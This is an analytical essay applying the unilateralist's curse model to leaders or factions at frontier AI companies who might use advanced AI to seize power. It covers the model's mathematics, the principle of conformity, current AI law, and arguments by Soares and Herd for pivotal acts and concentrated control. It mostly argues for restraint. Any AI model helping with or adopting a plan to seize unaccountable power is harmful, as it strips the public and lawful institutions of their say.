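# The unilateralist's curse and AI insiders who would take control alone

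## Why the most optimistic actor decides

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group whose members can each act alone to take a harmful step too often, because the member most optimistic about the step decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect and gave a short mathematical model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The members in the model all want what is good for people in general and disagree only about whether a particular step would achieve it, yet the group takes harmful steps more often than any one member would if the choice were hers alone. This result bears on what a leader or small faction at a company developing advanced AI should do on becoming convinced that the world would be better off under their control.

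The plainest historical example in the 2016 paper is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many settlers could have brought some in. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, asked his family in England to send him some to hunt. Twenty-four arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859 and were taken to his estate at Barwon Park. (The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* puts the number he released at 13.) Within three years there were thousands, and within about fifty they had spread across almost the whole continent. They still cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million a year. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", but the quotation is weakly sourced. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a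 working-paper version of the same argument, takes it from a 2007 magazine article.

There is stronger evidence that one man's shipment did the damage. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australasia, Britain and France. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres, which they traced to Austin's release. People had brought rabbits to Australia at least 90 times between 1788 and 1859, according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, but none of those populations became invasive. Most were domestic animals, while Austin's were partly wild. Earlier introductions that looked similar had not led to disaster, so Austin had some reason to expect the same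 of his. The rabbits are a good example of one person deciding for a whole continent, but a weaker example of an optimist overriding more cautious judges, since Bostrom and colleagues name nobody who considered releasing wild rabbits and decided against it.

Other examples in the paper come closer to that. In an invented example, a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a strain that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. In a real example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans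 were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he chose wrongly in 1939. They focus on the fact that several physicists could have made the choice and only one had to.

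They call this a unilateralist situation: each member of a group can undertake an initiative, or spoil it, whatever the others do or think. ("Initiative" just means the step in question.)

### The model

Suppose that N people are each considering the same initiative. It has a true value, V*, which measures how good or bad it would be for the common good, and which does not depend on who carries it out. Nobody sees V* directly. Each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error, and the errors are independent, so that one person's overestimate makes nobody else's any more likely. Each person then acts if her estimate comes out above zero and otherwise does nothing. (Zero is her threshold, the estimated value above which she acts.)

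Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the initiative is harmful, V* is negative, and a person acts only when her error is bigger than −V*, which is what it takes to lift her estimate from below zero to above it. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the chance that she rightly holds back is F(−V*). For the initiative not to happen, all N people have to hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. So the chance that at least one person acts is

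P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

To put numbers in, let the errors follow a standard normal curve (the familiar bell shape, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1) and let V* be −1. The initiative is then harmful by exactly the size of a typical error. A single person goes ahead only if her error exceeds +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. She is a decent judge, right about five times in six. Four such people have a 49.9% chance of producing at least one who acts, and five have a 57.8% chance. (Bostrom and colleagues put four people past 50%. By their own formula four fall just short and the fifth takes the group over.)

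| People who can each act alone | Chance that at least one acts when V* = −1 | Average error in the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 1.87 |

The people in every row of the table are as careful and well informed as the lone judge in the top row. The chance of a mistake rises with N because F(−V*) is below 1, so its powers shrink toward zero. The 2013 version contains a short proof that P therefore approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is worse than that limit. In that case, nobody ever makes a big enough mistake and P stays at zero.

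The right-hand column explains the middle one. When any one person can act, only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives the average gap between the highest and lowest of five standard normal draws as 2.325. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the highest draw averages half that, or 1.16. If V* is −1, the most optimistic of five people will on average estimate the initiative's value at +0.16 and go ahead. No single formula covers groups of every size, but Teichroew published numerical values for groups of up to twenty in 1956, as *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) mentions. Going from one person to five adds 1.16 standard deviations to the average overshoot, and going from five to twenty adds only another 0.71. The first few extra people therefore add most of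 the overshoot, which matters in any setting where only a few people could act.

The result depends on how large the harm is relative to the typical error. If everyone's errors are halved, an initiative of value −1 lies two standard deviations below zero instead of one, and the chance that at least one of five people acts drops from 57.8% to 10.9%. Good evidence therefore weakens the curse a great deal. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong makes the converse point about rare catastrophes. With little data, he argues, people have to rely on their models, their conclusions vary widely, and the curse "bites harder". The rest of his paper is mostly about where existing institutions already keep the problem in check.

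The expected loss from a harmful initiative is the harm multiplied by the chance that someone acts. If an initiative is very slightly harmful, at least one of five people will nearly always misjudge it and act, but little is lost. An extremely harmful one would do great damage, but if errors follow a normal curve, hardly anybody will mistake it for good. For five people, the expected loss is greatest when V* is close to −1, where it is about 0.58. A single judge's worst expected loss is about 0.17. The most dangerous initiatives are therefore those bad enough to matter and unclear enough that a reasonable person could think them good. All of these figures depend on the normal curve, which Bostrom and colleagues use as an illustration. If large errors are more common than the curve allows, the most dangerous range extends to more catastrophic initiatives.

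### What the result does and does not need

Everyone in the model acts for the common good, so selfishness plays no part in the curse. Bostrom and colleagues define the common good loosely. It includes the wellbeing of all persons, and may also include how that wellbeing is distributed and other things. Someone who acts for private gain can also do harm, but that is a separate problem that would remain even if every estimate were perfect.

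The curse doesn't require anyone to be biased. Even if each person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, the group tilts toward action because one willing person is enough. A bias toward optimism would make harmful initiatives more likely still, but it would also do so for a person deciding alone. A bias toward pessimism has the opposite effect, and Bostrom and colleagues allow in their 2013 working paper that it may roughly cancel the curse in some cases, though they suspect such cases are rare. Even a pessimistic group has a most optimistic member, and as long as large overestimates remain possible, adding people keeps raising the chance that one of them acts.

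The model requires people's errors to be independent, or at least not identical. If all N people reason from the same flawed premise, there are in effect fewer than N separate judgments. The model also requires the initiative to have the same value whoever undertakes it. This second assumption is easy to overlook in the rabbit example, but much harder to overlook when the initiative is taking power, because its value may depend on who takes it.

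The curse is worse when an action is irreversible, but it also applies to actions that can be undone. If the others can undo what the optimist has done, the harm is smaller, though undoing it still takes effort and they may not notice the damage in time. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that the two sides could waste effort by repeatedly doing and undoing the same action.

### Good initiatives

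When a step is beneficial rather than harmful, a group whose members can each act alone will almost never fail to take it. If V* is +1, a single person wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but all five members of a group hold back only about once in 10,000 cases.

Whether the extra good steps make up for the extra bad ones depends on the mix of initiatives that come along. Suppose that good and bad initiatives are equally common, and that their true values follow the same bell curve around zero as the errors in people's estimates. Bostrom and colleagues assume this in one of their examples. Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40 per initiative on average. One fallible person following her own estimate gains 0.28. Five people who can each act alone gain 0.21 between them, and twenty gain 0.09. (For N people, the average gain is the expected highest of N + 1 standard normal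 draws, divided by N + 1.) The five would do better to pick one of themselves at random and follow only that person's estimate, even though this discards four of their five estimates.

These results depend on what share of the possible initiatives are beneficial. The freedom to act alone mostly helps when nearly all of them are, and it is worse than the figures above when most are harmful. Anyone who applies the curse to a real decision therefore needs an estimate, from outside the model, of how often steps of that kind turn out well.

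### Auctions, juries and vetoes

Economists had already found the same structure in auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Several bidders independently estimate what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, and by more when there are more bidders. As Armstrong points out, everyone else in the room judged that the item was not worth the price. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues call the corresponding advice for a unilateralist situation, that each person should become less ready to act alone, the principle of conformity.

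In the winner's curse, a bidder wants something for herself and bears the loss if she overpays, whereas a unilateralist wants what is good for everyone, and everyone bears the loss if she is wrong. Regular bidders also have good reason to learn caution over time, but someone who makes a single enormous decision on behalf of others can't learn from repeated experience.

The jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 seems to point in the opposite direction, because it shows that larger groups decide better under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem as being about a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that the voters are independent and that they are competent, which in the simplest version means that each is more likely to be right than wrong.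 Larger groups are then more likely to choose correctly than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty as the group grows. The survey *Jury theorems* calls these two conclusions growing reliability and infallibility.

(Bostrom and colleagues describe the theorem as being about the group's average estimate. That is a close relative of what Condorcet proved, and the contrast they want to draw survives the correction.)

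The five people from the worked example satisfy both of Condorcet's conditions. Each independently has an 84.1% chance of seeing that an initiative of value −1 is harmful. The initiative goes ahead 3.1% of the time if they take a majority vote, 1.3% if they act on the average of their estimates, and 57.8% if any one of them can act alone. The people and their combined evidence are the same in every case, so the decision rule alone determines whether the group is much wiser than its members or much more reckless.

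Letting everyone block an initiative is not necessarily the safest rule. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse has a mirror image, which arises when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation and any one person can spoil it. They illustrate this with the Norse story in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. More ordinary cases include a treaty that every signatory must ratify, and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes simply protect a national interest, as the paper acknowledges, but some may come from a sincere belief that the resolution would do harm. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying that it would impede peace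 talks.

When each person can veto an initiative, the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, and the most pessimistic person decides. If five well-meaning people each have a veto over an initiative worth +1, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of them blocks it by mistake, while harmful initiatives almost never get through. Requiring unanimous consent therefore prevents the original curse but creates the opposite problem, in which good initiatives are blocked too often. That loss may well be worth accepting when the step in question could be catastrophic and permanent.

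### An AI company as the group

Armstrong thinks the curse applies most strongly where society has not yet set up protections. His example is future AI, a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm. He had in mind companies releasing products to very large numbers of people. Someone who might seize power is a more extreme case, and applying the model to it requires two definitions. An insider is a person with privileged access to, or authority over, the systems of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models). Chief executives and senior researchers are insiders, and a small faction that acts together counts as one insider. Taking control means using advanced AI to gain power over a state or the world without the consent of the people affected or of lawful institutions.

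The N people in the model are then the insiders who could each take control without the others' help or despite their opposition. Their number is disputed. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group might seize power with AI, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try, so the relevant group may extend beyond any one company. The initiative is taking control, and V* is how much better or worse things would go for everyone if an insider took control than if nobody did. V* has to include the chance that the attempt fails, or succeeds and turns out badly. No insider can observe V*, so each estimates it from guesses about how dangerous AI is, what rivals will do, and how wisely the new holders of power would behave. There is very little experience to check these guesses against, so the errors could be large, and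 the model predicts the most trouble when they are.

The model fits imperfectly in one respect. It assumes that V* is the same whoever acts, whereas most people who contemplate taking power think it matters a great deal that they are the ones who take it. The model applies well when several insiders are weighing the same plan, with the same people in charge at the end. When each would put himself in charge, there are several initiatives with different values, and a different mechanism applies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to build artificial general intelligence in which each side believes itself safer than its rival. The worse a side thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it then has to get there first. The paper also calls this the unilateralist's curse, crediting Bostrom and colleagues, but this effect depends on each side's belief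 in its own superiority and would occur with only two competitors and no spread of random errors. Both effects may well occur together, since the most hopeful of several insiders may also be convinced that he is safer than the others, but evidence that one is occurring doesn't show that the other is.

When N = 1, the formal effect disappears. The formula reduces to 1 − F(−V*), the ordinary chance that one person is mistaken, and the highest estimate is the only estimate, with an average error of zero. A chief executive who is the only person in the world able to take control can still be wrong, self-deceived or corrupt, but the unilateralist's curse does not apply to him, because his optimism has not singled him out from a group. Anyone who invokes the curse against a single leader therefore needs to argue that others could also take control, perhaps people at rival companies, or colleagues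 with the same access who have already considered it and held back.

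## The case that a convinced insider should hold back

Suppose an insider becomes convinced that he should take control, then finds that colleagues with the same access, the same facts and the same wish to do good have considered it and would not. The argument for restraint is that their refusal is evidence against his judgment. In such a group, the person with the highest estimate of the value of taking control has usually overestimated it, and he now appears to be that person. His certainty doesn't count in his favour, because whoever had made the biggest mistake would feel just as certain.

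We can use the model to estimate roughly how far this should move him. Suppose V* follows a standard normal distribution, so that the step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone evaluates it, and people's errors have the same spread. On average, half of any estimate is then error. If the insider's estimate is +0.8, his best guess at the true value is +0.4, and with nobody else's opinion to go on he should proceed. If he then learns that three colleagues, each of whom would have acted on any estimate above zero, all had estimates below zero, his best guess drops to about −0.45. He would need an estimate of about +2.5 to outweigh theirs, and under these assumptions only about one person in twenty-five would get one that high.

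This calculation assumes that each colleague's judgment is as good as his, and he may have grounds to deny that. He may know something they don't. The natural remedy then is to tell them and see whether they change their minds. If they don't, he can no longer use that fact to explain the disagreement. Or they may be holding back because they fear for their jobs, not because they think the step is harmful. In that case their inaction is weak evidence about V*, and he needs to find out what they actually think.

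He may also believe that he would handle the technology more safely than anyone else. This belief is evidently common among people in his position, and at most one of them can be right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that leaders of several major AI laboratories have given it as a reason for joining the race.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues turn the argument into a rule, the principle of conformity. Under this rule, someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or spoil an initiative alone, by enough to remove the curse if everyone in that situation did the same. The principle doesn't forbid acting alone, because the aim is for the group to undertake neither too many initiatives nor too few. An insider could follow it and still act if his estimate of the action's value were high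 enough or if very few others could do the same thing.

The paper describes three models for complying. Group members can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. Each can adjust his estimate to allow for the curse. Or each can keep his opinion but defer to the group, or to an agreed procedure, on what to do.

Sharing information is the obvious first step, and it can end the disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who begin with the same prior beliefs cannot continue to disagree once each one's conclusion is common knowledge among them. Real people don't begin with the same priors, however, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree about big projects after a full briefing and a long discussion. Talking also takes time, and the people who could act may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information is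 itself dangerous, as with the airborne HIV strain, so sharing it widely would amount to taking the disputed step.

An insider who tells his colleagues that he plans to take control gives them the chance to stop him, so he has a strong reason to consult only those he expects to agree. If five people join a faction because they like the plan, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the plan is good than the agreement of five people picked in some other way.

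### Allowing for being the most optimistic

An insider who can't safely consult anyone can still correct his own estimate of a plan's value. In the model, his decision only matters if nobody else acts, because otherwise the plan goes ahead whatever he does. So he should ask what the plan would be worth if everyone else had decided against it and his estimate were the highest. He can do this without knowing what the others think, though he needs some idea of how many there are. Careful bidders at auctions make the same correction, which economists call bid shading.

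In symbols, let e be his estimate and v a possible true value of the step. If he knew only his own estimate, he would give each v a weight of

φ(v) × φ(e − v)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first factor is how plausible v was at the outset, and the second is how likely he was to make an error of exactly e − v. If his estimate is also the highest of N, the weight becomes

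φ(v) × φ(e − v) × F(e − v)ᴺ⁻¹

The new factor is the chance that all the other N − 1 people made smaller errors than his. This chance is small when v is large, because if the step were that good, somebody else would probably have rated it higher. His best guess at the value therefore falls, and it falls further with every extra person.

Bostrom and colleagues then look for the threshold that would serve the group best if everyone used it, which is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The rest of the table follows from the formula in their 2013 working paper.

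| People who could each act alone | Best threshold | Expected value of the step if the highest estimate is +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.54 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 1.13 | −0.23 |

On these assumptions, a leader who estimates the value of taking control at +0.8 should go ahead if nobody else, or only one other person, has the power to do it. With two others the decision is almost exactly balanced, and with three he should refrain. His evidence and the quality of his reasoning are the same in each case. But the more people who could have acted, the more likely it is that the one who wants to act has overestimated the value.

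He might think that if the other three are all being this careful, he can safely go back to trusting his own estimate. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that he would gain nothing by it. The theorem covers people who have the same goals and equally good information but can't communicate. The best strategy that they could all share is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no one of them can improve the expected result by departing from it alone. (The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* builds an objection on similar reasoning, though it grants that rational people would do far better still with a majority vote.)

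When the evidence is crude, the best shared strategy can be to act on it only some of the time, at random. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person sees only a red or a green light, and that a green light is right 75% of the time. If good and bad steps are equally common and equally large, five people do best if each acts on a green light only about 43% of the time. If all five always acted on green, about three in four bad steps would go ahead, because it takes only one person to act.

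All of these figures assume even odds that the step is good, which is generous for taking control, because the average has to include attempts that fail and attempts that succeed and then go badly. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, another forum post, adds a moral reason to start lower. It argues that gathering enough power to take over the world is wrong whatever the intentions, because everyone else abruptly loses their say, even if many of them are happy with the outcome. If the insider starts from an average of −1 instead of 0, he needs an estimate above +1 to act even when nobody else could. If three others could act, the threshold is about +1.5. The leader at +0.8 should then hold back however few rivals he has. For a lone actor, that conclusion comes entirely from the starting point, not from the curse, and he may well dispute that starting point. If he thinks waiting is the greater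 danger, he will start above zero, and all the thresholds will fall.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation properly. Human reasoning is limited, and the value of a real decision can seldom be reduced to a single number. An insider would also have to guess how many others could act and how far their errors overlap with his. He can be much surer of the correction's direction than of its size, since it always makes him more cautious. Most of the increase in caution comes with the first few others who could act.

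### Deferring while still convinced

Under the remaining option, the insider can go on thinking and saying that the world would be better off under his control, while accepting that the decision isn't his to make. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". In their 2013 paper, they compare it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, on which a person normally has reason to obey an authority when he would do better by following its directives than by relying on his own judgment. An insider in a unilateralist situation may be in that position even if his judgment is better than that of the people he defers to, because it is likely to prevail only when it is too optimistic.

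The insider could defer in several ways. The strangest is to let an arbitrary member of the group decide, such as the tallest, which is the paper's example. Nobody would adopt this rule, but it would remove the curse even though the tallest person is no wiser than the rest and nobody has to exchange any information. A majority vote among those able to act is more sensible. It needs only a yes or a no from each person, and a wild estimate counts as just one vote.

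Bostrom and colleagues compare these rules for a group of five and plot the results as curves. The figures below follow from the same assumptions, and the last column is the average gain per initiative.

| Rule for five people | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V* = +1) doesn't | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on his own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| One arbitrary person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
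| Each acts only above 1.13 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

Someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.40, and a simple vote achieves most of that gain. Even the arbitrary decider cuts the chance of the harmful step by nearly three quarters. Each of these rules also prevents some good steps, which will matter a great deal to an insider who thinks his step would save the world. But if the only possible values were +1 and −1, and they were equally likely, he would have to consider losing a good step nearly ten times as bad as taking a harmful one before letting everyone follow their own estimate beat the higher threshold. This is because the threshold prevents about 50 of every 100 harmful steps and about 5 of every 100 good ones.

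A real vote requires the voters to know of each other and to discuss the plan openly. Where they can't, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an imagined vote, in which each person acts only if he judges that most of those able to act would be in favour. If he predicts the others correctly, this works as well as a real vote. If he has only his own estimate, it achieves nothing in the even-odds model, because anyone with a positive estimate should expect most other people's to be positive too. They therefore say that an imagined vote helps provided that the optimists realise they are optimists. An insider will usually have some evidence about this, if only the fact that nobody else with his access has done what he is considering.

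The last norm is to defer to existing laws and customs when the curse would disappear if everyone did so. If no suitable institution exists, people can sometimes create one. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists paused their work on recombinant DNA so that they could settle the safety questions together, and they kept to the moratorium until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. This norm rules out taking control alone, because that would mean bypassing lawful institutions.

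Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the norm has weaknesses. Institutions can be biased, and national laws don't solve an international problem. If every insider obeys his own government, the government that most favours the step will allow it, so the curse will apply to nations instead of individuals.

Their 2013 paper also raises a worry, dropped from the published version, that conformity may help groups that are already too powerful. A criminal cartel may survive only because none of its bosses walks out, and society would be better off if each boss followed his own judgment. A faction planning to take control could use the principle against a member with doubts, telling him that he is the outlier and shouldn't spoil the plan alone. But he is an outlier only within a group that formed around the plan. Bostrom and colleagues allow for a wider group of judges, partly to avoid condemning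 Daniel Ellsberg for leaking the Pentagon Papers, and the doubter may well be in the majority there.

### Where safeguards are missing

In his 2016 response, Armstrong accepts the theory but argues that people often don't need to act on it, because society already guards against the curse. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the world's objections, because countries settle such matters through long negotiations. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development. She may be the most optimistic of many researchers, but the later stages exist to catch any mistake she makes.

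He thinks individuals need to allow for the curse themselves in three kinds of case. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, a method designed for ordinary research hazards. The second is weak regulation. In the 1920s, for example, governments had no effective way to catch the harm from leaded petrol. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. He wrote that future AI would combine all three. An insider who takes control also differs greatly from the drug researcher, because no later stage of testing follows a successful seizure of power.

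Legislators have since passed laws on advanced AI, so the point about weak regulation should be reconsidered. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first in the United States to address the safety of frontier models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections. The law itself, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers risks from a developer's own use of its models as well as from their release. But it defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it might not cover a seizure of control that hurt few people and did little damage.

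One of the law's requirements bears directly on insiders. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. While amending the bill, lawmakers made these summaries confidential, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to another analysis for the Legislature. The company also writes the summaries itself, so a chief executive who wanted to hide something would be in a good position to do it.

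The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes somewhat closer to the problem. It is voluntary, and gives companies one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, as its chairs say in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies must always assess under the Code:

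- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control here means that people lose control of a model, which is a different danger from a leader with a perfectly obedient one. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that companies should also consider wider risks, including harm to democratic processes. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the security requirements cover insider risks. Together, these provisions could apply to an employee or a small faction, but they are a weaker check on a chief executive because the company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable.

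Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. States have also faced federal opposition to their own rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

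Some federal proposals would go further than any of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised version would add audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Another planned bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

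Armstrong's description of AI as under-regulated is therefore less accurate than it was in 2016, but it still largely fits the case of an insider. The Californian and European rules mainly require companies to assess, reduce and report risks, which makes an outsider more likely to notice a plan to take control. They don't require a leader to get an outsider's agreement before he uses a model inside his own company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let an outsider overrule him if the Secretary found out in time.

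## The case that someone may have to act alone

An insider can defer to others only if someone competent is there to decide. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people, argued that nobody is. He wrote that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because no such collaboration exists, he argued, the task of preventing an existential catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

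Soares defends the idea of a pivotal act, a single drastic step that would use advanced AI to end the danger of others building dangerous AI. He partly agrees with people who object that a small part of humanity shouldn't have so much control over the future. He thinks those who act should stabilise the situation, so that nobody is about to destroy the world, and then leave the larger question of humanity's future to some healthy process that gives people's morals room to improve. They shouldn't lock in their own values, or even those of their whole generation, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs.

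He also thinks a committee would do the job badly, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today. In the five-person model, a majority vote produces an average gain of 0.35, against 0.28 for a lone judge, but that comparison leaves out delay and infighting. If these reduced the value of the committee's decisions by more than a fifth, it would do worse than one of its members picked at random to decide alone.

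Soares argues that getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers intend (the alignment problem) takes unusual competence and sanity, and that people with those qualities will tend to see why they should give that much power back. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of already want to do so. But none of them has been in that position yet, and they may not be the ones running a company when it becomes possible to take that much power.

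Soares doesn't discuss what happens if several people are at ground zero together. Their estimates of the value of acting would differ, and the most optimistic of them would act for all. One of his own requirements makes this problem harder to avoid. He says that if those who act do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who they are, because each would hand the future to the same sort of process. The step would then have the same value whoever took it, so the model of the curse fits well.

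He could reply that doing nothing means almost certain disaster, so acting starts out with a high expected value. This helps less than one might expect. Under the earlier assumptions, but with the step's average value raised from zero to one standard deviation above zero, someone who alone could act should go ahead on any estimate above −1. If three others could act too, the best shared threshold is about +0.6, compared with +1 when the average is zero. Raising the average to +2 lowers the threshold only to about +0.2. If the step were likely to be that good, one of the others would probably have taken it already, so their inaction counts heavily against it.

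Soares and MIRI have since campaigned for governments to do the most urgent part of the work together. In a 2025 book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. MIRI researchers have also drafted an agreement under which states would not develop it until they could do so safely. They accept that this could erode a country's technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they think racing would be worse. The campaign is consistent with the 2022 argument, which was about what to do if no competent collaboration exists. But an insider who shares Soares's fears could try campaigning for such an agreement before acting alone.

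No such halt is in force, and people inside the companies say openly that the danger is unsolved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The lack of a plan supports Soares's premise that nobody has the situation under control, but it also counts against acting alone. A pivotal act needs an AI that reliably does what its holder wants, and an insider who attempted one without such an AI would add to the danger.

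### Fewer hands

Suppose instead that alignment succeeds and powerful AI obeys whoever owns it. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) argues that the safest practical course may then be to leave artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the hands of one person or a small group. He thinks that if many people control AI that can invent weapons and build better AI, one of them will eventually use it destructively. His earlier post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) suggests that the least ethical of them would act first, because more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

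Herd makes the argument in words, but its arithmetic is familiar. If each of N people has an independent chance p of using AI destructively, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person has a 1% chance of being vicious, the chance that at least one of them is vicious is about 10% for ten people and 63% for a hundred. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, with honest error in place of viciousness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude from it that each person able to act should become more reluctant to do so. Herd concludes that fewer people should be able to act, since he can't count on the vicious to restrain themselves.

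The history of the hydrogen bomb fits this pattern up to a point. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together for themselves and published it. They weren't vicious, though; they believed secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny, and they acted alone to spread power more widely.

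Herd puts the chance of a very bad outcome under a single ruler at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control, though he stresses that he is very uncertain. He expects most rulers to turn out well, partly because he thinks secure power would improve them. If he is right about the 1–10%, one ruler looks much safer than a hundred people who each have a 1% chance of attempting destruction, because the chance that at least one of them tries is 63%. But this comparison assumes that every attempt succeeds. If the other ninety-nine could stop all but one attempt in a hundred, the total risk would drop to about 1%, at the bottom of Herd's range for a single ruler.

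Herd disagrees on a similar point with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, with whom he published a companion debate. They revised their statements over about ten rounds in a month, until neither wanted to change anything more. cousin_it argues that defences improve along with weapons. One person's AI might design a virus in a basement, but another's could find the cure, and powerful states could detect bigger weapons more easily. He also thinks that spreading power to the people it affects has usually gone well, as when mass famine ended in India after independence. He argues that rulers who didn't need their subjects' labour would have little reason to look after them, especially while competing with other rulers.

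Herd replies that defence would have to win in every field of conflict, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and that one failure could be enough. The alternative is to watch everyone closely enough to prevent attacks, but he points out that whoever did the watching would hold the kind of concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid. This is a serious difficulty for cousin_it's position, but it doesn't show that one ruler is safer. That depends almost entirely on how often defence would fail, and nobody has good estimates of that.

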